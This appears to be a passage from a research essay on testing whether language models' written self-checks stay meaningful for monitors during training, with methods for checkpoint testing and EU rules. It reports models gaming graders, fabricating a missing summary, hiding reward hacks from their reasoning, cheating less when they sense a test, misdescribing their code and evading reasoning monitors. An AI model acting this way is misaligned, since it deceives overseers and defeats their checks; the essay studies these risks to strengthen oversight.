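This calculation keeps the error rate at 5% throughout, but training also makes the model more accurate. If only 2% of steps were wrong by the end of the run, a "wait" would follow an error about 6% of the time, roughly half as often as in the base model. Once the error rate falls below about 4.1%, a "wait" from the trained model is less likely to follow an error than one from the base model, because the drop in errors outweighs the improvement in the alarm.

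A monitor that only counts reflective words would make a larger error. Over this run, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 52% to 85% while "wait" became about 2.5 times as frequent. Counting each "wait" as a fixed amount of doubt would have given the model a higher doubt score as its accuracy improved.

All of these figures come from one training run and from arithmetic errors that the researchers planted. A model's own mistakes may be harder for it to detect, which would lower the hit rate. The test also doesn't cover wrong assumptions or misread questions, where no individual calculation is wrong.

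### A steadier alarm after fine-tuning

The meaning of the markers changed much less in the OLMo-3 Think models, where reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on reasoning traces. For these models, Kou and colleagues report results for any reflection marker, including "hmm" and "actually". The last column below is calculated from their figures, again assuming that 5% of steps are wrong.

| Reinforcement-learning run | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c | Chance that a marker follows an error |
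|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL, 7 billion parameters | 0.57 → 1.09 | 0.11 → −0.24 | 8% → 10% |
| Think, 7 billion | 0.82 → 1.02 | −0.14 → −0.19 | 9% → 10% |
| Think, 32 billion | 0.97 → 0.86 | −0.20 → −0.05 | 9% → 9% |

Measurements of the alarm on a fine-tuned Think model would have stayed roughly accurate after reinforcement learning, but those from the zero-RL run would soon have been out of date. Kou and colleagues conclude that anyone who reads such markers as evidence should measure them on the particular checkpoint in use. They acknowledge that their findings could help someone evade a monitor that relies on markers, but expect the findings to help people who build monitors more.

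### The case for reading the whole trace

A monitor can read much more of a model's reasoning than one word. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model needs its written reasoning as working memory on hard tasks, so a monitor may be able to see a plan to misbehave before the model carries it out. The paper's subtitle calls this "a new and fragile opportunity". It is fragile because later changes in training could make the reasoning less informative.

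In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues used 13 evaluations across 24 environments to test how well such monitoring works. OpenAI, which introduced the tests, reported that monitoring a model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone.

A reasoning trace can leave out what determined the answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where the model used the hint to choose its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. A model could therefore write a sensible check of its answer without revealing where the answer came from.

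The working-memory argument also covers fewer tasks as models become able to do more without writing. In September 2026, the AI news site Transformer reported on tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by the UK's AI Security Institute. Without any written reasoning, the model could solve mathematics problems that take a human expert about half an hour. It could also check its work on such problems without writing anything for a monitor to read, much as Huginn revises its answers.

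GPT-6 Astra could also control what it wrote. In one test, researchers told several models to answer a question while reasoning in writing about something else, and only Astra managed it. In its safety overview for the model, OpenAI says that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but that the evidence for this comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI also says that it found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and that the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

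These tests show what a model can do when asked. They imply that a capable model could write a convincing "let me verify this" without verifying anything, but they don't show that models commonly do so unprompted.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can also unintentionally make a trace less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

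The shortcuts were reward hacks, solutions that earn a good score without doing the task as intended. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

A monitor that searched the reasoning for talk of shortcuts would therefore have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. If the number of hacks rose in line with the 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. This suggests that the model still discussed most of its hacks but used fewer of the telltale words, though the three figures come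 from different measures, so the calculation may be inaccurate.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. In that run, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although it compares only two runs.

Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same argument should apply to expressions of doubt. Nobody has yet tested this, but if a reward favoured confident-looking traces, a model could learn to leave out "wait" and "I'm not sure" without making fewer mistakes. The hit rate in the alarm test would then fall.

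### Checking the work or checking the grader

So far, a "check" has meant a test of whether the answer is right, but a model in training can also check whether its answer will satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores its output and determines its reward. For example, a model that has written a sorting program might continue "Wait, does this handle an empty list?" or "Wait, do the tests include an empty list?" Both passages are reflective and may improve the score, but only the first is a reliable sign that the model is trying to write a correct program.

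*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a case in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. The model read the grading script, found that it checked only the format of the submissions, and made up a summary of the missing article. It had noticed the problem and examined the situation carefully, as one would want from self-checking, but it used what it learned to satisfy the script.

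Their study compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Across eight settings, the later model in every pair exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. All six models they tested at two levels of reasoning effort exploited flaws more often at the higher level, although the error bars overlapped for three of them.

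The smallest rise, 32%, was in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 Think model. That model is similar to the one whose reflection markers hardly changed their meaning in the alarm test. So a model's response to arithmetic errors may stay stable even when the way it treats its grader changes.

After reinforcement learning, the models also wrote more often about facts that make gaming possible, such as that they could get a high score without doing the task. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had started to reason about these facts or were only writing down what they already took into account. Researchers face the same difficulty when a model starts to write "wait" more often.

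### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that pursues the intended task and one that pursues its grader's approval act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so we can't distinguish them by their ordinary behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished them by changing what a model believed.

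The researchers made two copies of a checkpoint and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an AI behaved, so that the model would have no example behavior to imitate. The researchers then put both copies in a situation where the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise.

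They applied this to two checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

| Checkpoint | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The model's belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded. A tester who saw only that condition would have concluded that training had improved the model.

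The researchers found the same upward trend in an average over 14 coding evaluations that used harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks. They also tried the method on models deliberately trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right party every time in a test on short Python tasks. One reason for caution is that, at the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer, probably because they drew the model's attention to honesty. The results also come from one run without safety training, and vigji looked for reward-seeking in OLMo-3 without finding it.

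Written reasoning reveals only some of this behaviour. In tests designed to bring it out, the two o3 checkpoints wrote about their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action without any written reasoning about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activations found signs of unwritten grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

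### When the model checks whether it is in a test

A model may also consider whether anyone is testing it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The test used one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

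The same post shows how a model's account of its work can mislead a reader. Fable described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered. An automatic grader marked these attempts as cheating, but peralice at first thought the grader was faulty because Fable's explanations seemed honest. A monitor that read only the explanations would have made the same mistake.

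OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning about how a model will be graded or rewarded. A revision to the card cautions that not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because of this awareness of being evaluated. The GPT-6.2 Astra system card, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the next version showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

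Written reasoning about a grader is useful to a monitor, even if the behaviour is unwelcome, because it includes the stated purpose of the self-check. The Google accident suggests that penalising such remarks could remove them without changing the behaviour.

### Training a model to report on itself

A monitor can also ask the model what it did. The answers are unreliable, partly because developers train models to be accurate about the world rather than about themselves. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tries to fix this by giving a model a second role, the observer, which answers questions about the first role, the assistant. The two roles share weights, so the observer can draw on the computation that produced the assistant's reply. In one example, the assistant claimed to have run some code when it hadn't, and repeated the claim when the user asked. The observer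 reported that the code had never run.

The researchers trained the observer on Qwen3.6-27B in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning first taught it to predict how the assistant would respond to a prompt, and to infer hidden instructions, such as to speak like a pirate, from the assistant's reply. Reinforcement learning then taught it to reason before answering. For example, it had to estimate the probability that the assistant would behave in a certain way if someone edited the prompt, and it received a higher reward the closer its estimate was to the frequency in actual samples. Throughout both stages, additional training kept the assistant's behaviour close to the original.

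They then tested whether the observer could recognise flattery, lies under pressure, reward hacking and similar behaviour, none of which had been in its training. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen bad transcript as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing scores 0.5. These are averages when each method answered at once, without reasoning:

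| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant fine-tuned to be honest | 0.864 |
| A different, more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Decoder that translates the assistant's activations into words | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |

When the methods reasoned first, the observer scored 0.823, about the same as the outside monitor GLM-5.3 at 0.822. Reinforcement learning had raised the observer's score from 0.719 and nearly tripled the length of its reasoning, but the observer still scored much higher when it answered immediately. The researchers suspect that the answer format caused this gap. They could read the exact probability the observer gave each option when it answered immediately, whereas after reasoning it had to write down a single rough percentage. But the outside monitor's score barely fell under the same change, so the format can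 fully explain the gap only if reasoning helped that monitor enough to offset the loss.

It is also unclear how much the observer gains from sharing the assistant's weights. Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence that access to the assistant's computation matters. But both models also scored well below the outside monitor, which had no such training. The two models may have been weaker judges to begin with, or the training may have made them worse, so the observer's whole lead over them can't be attributed to shared weights.

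Training the observer unexpectedly improved the baseline methods too. The score for asking the assistant directly rose from 0.776 to 0.892, and every other baseline improved on average. The cause is unclear. The assistant's behaviour may have become easier to recognise, or its ability to describe itself may have improved along with the observer's.

The study covers one model and includes only 40 reward-hacking cases. To make monitoring harder, the researchers used test transcripts in which the assistant wrote no reasoning, so the results don't show whether an observer would help someone who can already read a reasoning trace. The researchers also didn't test the observer on models with a hidden objective, where an accurate report would be most valuable.

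### When a model's own check counts as oversight

Oversight is useful because the overseer can catch what the worker missed. A check that repeats the worker's mistakes adds little, however careful it looks. Suppose a model gets 5% of its answers wrong and its check misses a fifth of the errors. If the check is equally likely to miss an error whatever its cause, 1% of answers are wrong and unflagged. If half of the errors instead come from a misconception that also affects the check, so that it always misses them, 3% of answers are wrong and unflagged. Improving the check until it misses only a twentieth of the errors not caused by a shared misconception lowers the rate to 0.25% in the first case, but only to about 2.6% in the second.

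Self-checks inside a trace are often not independent of the first attempt, because the model checks with the same knowledge and can still see that attempt. Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) found something similar on competition mathematics in *Behavior Cue Reasoning*. They trained two models to write a marker followed by their current best answer whenever it changed, then forced them to keep reasoning at points where they would have stopped. Qwen3-8B resumed its reasoning about 31% of the time and never changed its answer. GLM-Z1-9B changed its answer in 16% of cases. Some of the unchanged answers were no doubt right, but the extra reasoning was clearly not an independent check.

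A misconception that affects both the work and the check mainly makes honest mistakes harder to catch. Catching misconduct depends more on what the check is rewarded for. A model rewarded for its grader's approval has no incentive to report that it gamed the grader, even if it could report this accurately. If training can also change the judge, the judge may drift towards approving everything, as Command R7B did when it rewarded itself.

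The observer meets only some of these standards. It has its own reward, which depends only on accuracy, and its answers stay out of the assistant's context. But it shares the assistant's weights, and training one role changed the other. If training made the assistant deceptive, the observer might become deceptive too. The researchers therefore advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, which could teach the assistant to evade it. The same danger appeared in the Google run, where the penalty changed what the model wrote about its hacks more than it changed the hacking.

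Alternatively, the model can make its work easier to inspect and leave the judging to something else. In a second experiment, Cui and colleagues had a model cross a grid while avoiding hazards such as water or lava. The model marked each new move it considered. A simple external program checked these moves against the rules, and if the model settled on an unsafe one, the program used the last safe move instead. The success rate rose from 46% to 96%. Language models were much worse than the program at recognising unsafe moves. The experiment shows the value of separating the work from the checking, but the method wouldn't work everywhere, because few real tasks have rules that a short program can check almost perfectly.

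A monitor can also read a model's internal activations instead of relying on what it writes. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that its probes can detect this signal while a model is running. Like the word "wait", such a probe needs to be tested again when training continues.

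A self-check can be independent enough to catch a slip such as 17 × 24 = 398 if it uses a different method, as the second multiplication did. The reader can also repeat the check. But if a monitor wants to know whether the model gamed its grader, a reassuring sentence in the trace can't be tested this way, and the evidence has to come from something the model's reward doesn't control.

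## How to test for self-checking during a training run

Reflection markers and internal probes can change meaning during training, so anyone who relies on them has to test more than one checkpoint. Testing several checkpoints can also show when self-checking arose, but only if the researchers decide beforehand what to record. The argument over DeepSeek-R1-Zero has lasted partly because DeepSeek published raw counts of reflective words from a single run, without rates per thousand tokens.

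### Before reinforcement learning begins

The base model needs the most thorough test, because every later claim that training produced or amplified a behaviour is a comparison with it. Kou and colleagues recommend that any report of an "aha moment" state whether the base model already writes the marker, and how often. OLMo-3's base model wrote "wait" often on word problems and almost never after five worked science examples, so researchers should test with the prompt planned for the training run and at least one other.

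Developers should also record which data contained reasoning traces, how many tokens those traces contained, and at which stage of training they were used. Without such a record, we can still only guess where the "wait" in General-Reasoner came from. Developers who have to infer what their data contain, as DeepSeek did, could get a rough count by searching for worked solutions that include phrases like "let me check".

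The researchers should then write down what will count as the behaviour appearing. Kou and colleagues counted 17 of 18 zero-RL runs as lacking "wait", using a threshold of 0.05 uses per thousand tokens. With a threshold of 0.02, the count would have been 15 of 17. They fixed the threshold and six main predictions in advance. Three of the predictions failed, one was inconclusive and two went untested, so readers can at least see that Kou and colleagues did not choose them to fit the results.

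### What to measure at each checkpoint

The spontaneous rate shows what a monitor will meet in practice, and the elicited rate shows what the model can do when the text invites it. Since the second can be high long before the first, a test needs both, along with two controls:

| Measurement | What the model receives | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous rate | An ordinary question | How often the model checks its work unasked |
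| Elicited rate | The question, a faulty partial solution and a trigger such as "Wait," | Whether it can notice and repair an error |
| Error-free control | The same, with a correct partial solution | How often it objects when nothing is wrong |
| Unaided accuracy | The question alone, several times | Whether it could have solved the problem afresh |

Repeating the second and third tests without the trigger would show how much of the response is due to the trigger. The questions should stay the same throughout, as they did in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, so that differences in difficulty can't change the results.

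Each response then needs separate scores for the marker, the detection and the correction. Suppose the planted step in the pencil problem is 17 × 24 = 398. A model that writes "Wait, let me see" and carries on with 398 has produced only a marker. If it writes that 398 is wrong, it has detected the error, and if it then replaces 398 with 408, it has corrected it. A model that carries on with 398 but ends with 369 pencils has done none of these in writing, although its answer is right.

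Separate scores also make the control fairer. Suppose the planted step correctly gives 408, and the model writes "Wait, let me check", multiplies again and keeps 408. The alarm test counts this as a false alarm, which is correct for a monitor that relies only on the word "Wait". But the check was sensible, so a test of self-checking should count an error only if the model rejects 408.

### How many answers to sample

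A rare behaviour is easy to miss. If a fraction p of answers contain a self-check, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent answers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Zhu and colleagues found reflective terms in about 0.6% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers, so the third row below is a realistic case for a base model:

| True rate | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing one case | Chance of seeing one in 100 answers |
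|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99% |
| 1% | 299 | 63% |
| 0.6% | 498 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10% |

If a researcher sees no self-checks in n answers, the same formula gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the true rate. So 100 answers without a self-check are compatible with a rate as high as 3%, five times the rate in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Even 500 such answers only rule out rates above about 0.6%. A researcher who claims that a behaviour was absent should publish this limit.

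Researchers need many more answers to measure the rate of a rare behaviour than to see it once. Three cases in 500 answers are compatible with any true rate from about 0.1% to 1.7%. Researchers would need about 3,900 answers from each of two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.6% to 1.2%.

All these figures assume independent answers, but answers to the same question are often correlated. If that correlation is 0.2, then 4,000 answers, eight to each of 500 questions, are worth only about 1,670 independent ones. More questions are therefore better than more answers per question. Kou and colleagues account for the correlation by resampling whole problems when they calculate their intervals.

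Elicited tests need far fewer samples because the rates are higher. A test with about 45 openings of each kind would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one OLMo-3's base model showed in the alarm test (47.1% versus 19.9%).

During reinforcement learning, measuring the spontaneous rate takes little extra work because the model is already producing answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced 512 answers per training step, or 51,200 every hundred steps. Counting behaviours in these answers would reveal even very rare ones. However, the mix of training questions or the length limit may change during the run, so the counts can supplement a fixed test but not replace it.

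### How far apart to place the checkpoints

Suppose that the odds of a self-check double every 100 training steps, starting from a rate of 0.6%. This is perfectly steady growth, but how sudden it looks depends on how often the researchers test:

| Steps between tests | Measured rates | Largest rise between two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.6%, 61% | 60 points |
| 400 | 0.6%, 9%, 61% | 52 points |
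| 200 | 0.6%, 2%, 9%, 28%, 61% | 33 points |
| 100 | 0.6%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 9%, 16%, 28%, 44%, 61% | 17 points |

Someone who saw only the first row would probably report that self-checking emerged suddenly. The rate in this example takes about 630 steps to rise from 10% to 90%, so testing every 200 steps would put at least three checkpoints within the rise, which is about the minimum needed to tell a gradual rise from a sudden one.

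Kou and colleagues tested only one checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 1,900 of the OLMo-3 zero-RL run, so the decline of the form "Wait," (with a capital and a comma) may have been spread over as many as 900 steps. The run is therefore limited evidence for their claim that the decline was a change of level, not a gradual trend.

Researchers can save a checkpoint every 25 steps but test only one in every 64. Where two neighbouring results differ, they can test the midpoint between them and repeat with the half that contains the change, which narrows 1,600 steps to 25 in six more tests. This works only if the behaviour changes once. It would miss a brief swing like those Wen and colleagues found in OLMo-3, so they should also test a few checkpoints in stretches where nothing seems to have changed.

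### Why one run can't date a transition

Closely spaced checkpoints show when self-checking appears in one run, but the timing may vary with the random starting point, as it did for the simple skills that Baherwani and colleagues studied. Sampling more answers makes the estimate for that run more precise but doesn't show how much the timing varies between runs. Kou and colleagues point out that their intervals for the released OLMo-3 checkpoints cover only the error from sampling answers.

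Researchers can decide how many runs they need from the chance that the earliest and latest onsets will bracket the median onset. The median onset is the step by which half of all possible runs would have begun to check their work. A set of n runs fails to bracket it only if all n onsets fall on the same side, which happens with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. Three runs therefore bracket the median 75% of the time, five runs 94% and six runs 97%. Researchers should plot the runs separately, since averaging several jumps at different steps produces a smooth curve that doesn't resemble any of the individual runs.

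No developer will train a frontier model six times for this purpose. A cheaper option is to start several short reinforcement-learning runs from the same base model with different random seeds. These runs would show how much chance in reinforcement learning affects when self-checking appears, but not how much a different pretraining run would change the timing. Repeating both pretraining and reinforcement learning is realistic only for small models, and the timing may not carry over to large ones.

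### A change of temperature

The final model of the OLMo-3 zero-RL run wrote "wait" about 12 times per thousand tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6. The base model's rate stayed near 5 at both temperatures. If a team had tested the base model at 1.0 and the final model at 0.6, about five sixths of the final model's count would have come from the change in temperature.

A rate of 76.5 uses per thousand tokens means that about one token in 13 is "wait". Some responses had probably fallen into repeating the word, and 29.1% of all responses reached the length limit, compared with 17.8% for the base model. If a tenth of all tokens came from loops in which every second token was "wait", those loops would add 50 uses per thousand. Reporting the median response as well as the mean, and reporting finished responses separately, would show whether a few such responses had inflated the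 average.

The effect of temperature seems to change during training, so it can't be measured once and corrected for afterwards. At step 400, the rate of "wait" was 1.58 times the base rate with ordinary sampling and 1.55 times with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. This difference was very small, but it had become very large by the end of training.

Prompt, temperature, length limit and sampling method should stay fixed through the whole series so that the checkpoints are comparable. A monitor needs the rate at the settings people will use, so some checkpoints need a second test at those settings. A single interval also understates ordinary sampling variation. For General-Reasoner, Kou and colleagues give a rate of 0.29 with an interval from 0.24 to 0.34, while other decoding settings and seeds gave rates from 0.14 to 0.37.

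### Auditing the automated judge

Counting words is easy to automate, but deciding whether a passage really revises an earlier step usually takes a reader. Researchers often use another language model for this. Kou and colleagues checked two such judges against people, using 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 base model and a late checkpoint of its zero-RL run. A panel of ten annotators with PhD-level training discussed each sentence and agreed on a label, without seeing any suggested answer. The sample was then weighted to represent all the sentences at each checkpoint:

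| Who labelled the sentences | Revisions, base model | Revisions, late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.5% | 12.9% |

With Qwen2.5-7B as the only judge, revisions would have appeared to become half as common during reinforcement learning, but the human labels suggest that they became much more common. The problem was not obvious from the judge's agreement with the panel on individual sentences, which was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, not far below the other judge's 0.71.

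A constant error rate can't explain the reversal. In the base model's text, Qwen2.5-7B must have wrongly flagged at least 25% of the sentences that revised nothing. In the late checkpoint's text, it can't have wrongly flagged more than about 15% of such sentences, even if it missed every real revision. Its accuracy therefore depended on which checkpoint wrote the text, and applying the same correction to both figures would not have restored the trend.

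The audit is small, so the rates based on its human labels are uncertain too. The interval for the late checkpoint runs from 4.4% to 36.0%, and Kou and colleagues conclude only that the labels don't show revisions becoming rarer. Estimating a rate near 16% to within five percentage points would take about 200 randomly chosen sentences from each checkpoint. Annotators should not know which checkpoint a sentence comes from, and more than one should label each sentence independently so that researchers can measure agreement.

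Replacing the judge with a fixed rule does not guarantee accuracy either. In another experiment, Kou and colleagues wrote a program to detect whether a model had restated a quantity with a different value. A language model reviewed 50 of the program's detections and confirmed only five. It also found 19 such changes in other passages, all of which the program had missed. Whichever detector researchers use, they should compare its results with human labels at the start and end of the run before interpreting the trend in between.

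### What the rules require

The main European document on this is a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, whose safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced ones. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI have signed it, and xAI has signed the safety and security chapter. DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models supply much of the evidence on self-checking, are not listed as signatories. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

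The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They must run "lighter-touch model evaluations" at trigger points that they choose and justify, which can be defined by "time, training compute, development stages" or other measures. They must also carry out a full assessment "at least before placing the model on the market".

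The timing of tests affects whether they catch self-checking. The 2023 version of Anthropic's safety policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months. In OLMo-3, the word "wait" became a hundred times as common during a mid-training stage that had about 3% as many steps as pretraining. Effective compute would not have grown fourfold in that time, so under this policy only the three-month rule could have triggered a test. Testing at the end of each training stage would have caught the change.

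The code is also much less strict about the quality of these early tests. For full assessments, Appendix 3 requires scientific rigour, including "large enough sample sizes", statistical power and repeated tests under different conditions. The lighter evaluations "need not adhere to Appendix 3". A developer could therefore test 100 answers halfway through training, see no self-checks and still comply with the wording of the code. The reports that developers send to the EU's AI Office must include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, though the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples would include an example of a behaviour with a rate of 0.6% only about 3% of the time.

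The code lists the ability to evade human oversight and the ability to recognise an evaluation as possible sources of risk, though self-checking isn't among the risks it specifies. It also gives "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces" as an example of training data that a developer might filter out. A signatory that relies on reading its model's reasoning would therefore have good reason to include these tests.

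Outside evaluators often have little access and little time. Samwald and colleagues call for "adequate" access, which can include a model's activations and reasoning, and consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Their appendix on evaluations doesn't mention intermediate checkpoints, so evaluators would have to negotiate for them. Such access is possible, since Apollo Research and OpenAI jointly tested an early and a late checkpoint of o3. It need not delay training, because evaluators can test saved copies after the run ends.

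Anthropic substantially rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The version that took effect on July 8 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) centres on published Risk Reports, which describe the safety of the company's models "at the time of publication". Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. For AI that automates research, it plans to log all critical development activities and search the logs for training processes or data that conflict with its published principles. Logs like these could help to date a change in self-checking if they record where the reasoning traces were kept.

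### Is frequent testing worth the cost?

Testing takes a modest amount of compute. A test with 4,000 full answers requires about as much sampling as eight steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, so running one every 100 steps would add about 8% to the sampling. A test with 500 answers would add 1%. Planted-error tests take even less compute because the model only has to write a few sentences. Kou and colleagues allowed 300 tokens for each continuation in their alarm test, compared with up to 8,192 for most ordinary answers.

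Saved copies of large models are harder to store and secure. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, and a copy of a trillion-parameter model takes two terabytes. A thief could also steal any of these copies.

Frequent tests also produce false alarms. Four measurements at each of 100 checkpoints make 400 comparisons with the base model. If nothing had changed, about 20 of them would still be significant at the usual 5% level. Requiring a change to persist at the next checkpoint would remove most of these false alarms, but it would also miss brief changes.

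Using the results to steer training is a more serious problem. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest self-checking score, or adjusting the data until the score rises, could favour models that only look careful. Under the code, signatories may not train on outside evaluators' test runs without permission, and developers would be wise to protect their own test questions in the same way.

The main argument for testing only the final model is that it is the one people will use. Later training can strengthen, weaken or remove behavior seen in an earlier checkpoint, as it removed the planted "wait". A careful test of the final model is more useful for deciding whether it is safe to release than any number of tests of earlier checkpoints, so a developer with a small budget should spend it on testing the final model.

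A final test alone can't show that training has made a monitor less reliable. In Google's accidental run, only a comparison with the start of training showed that the reasoning had become less informative. A final test also comes too late to correct a run cheaply, and developers may already be using the model internally by then. The model may also get better at recognising tests as training continues. If so, results from earlier checkpoints would be among the few measurements taken before it could adapt its behaviour to tests.

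Developers can reasonably run the easier tests more often. They can count markers in the training answers continuously. They can run the planted-error tests and their controls at the end of each stage, every few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and whenever they change the reward, the data or the length limit. Human audits take the most work, so they are best kept for the start and end of the run and for any point where the automated measurements disagree.
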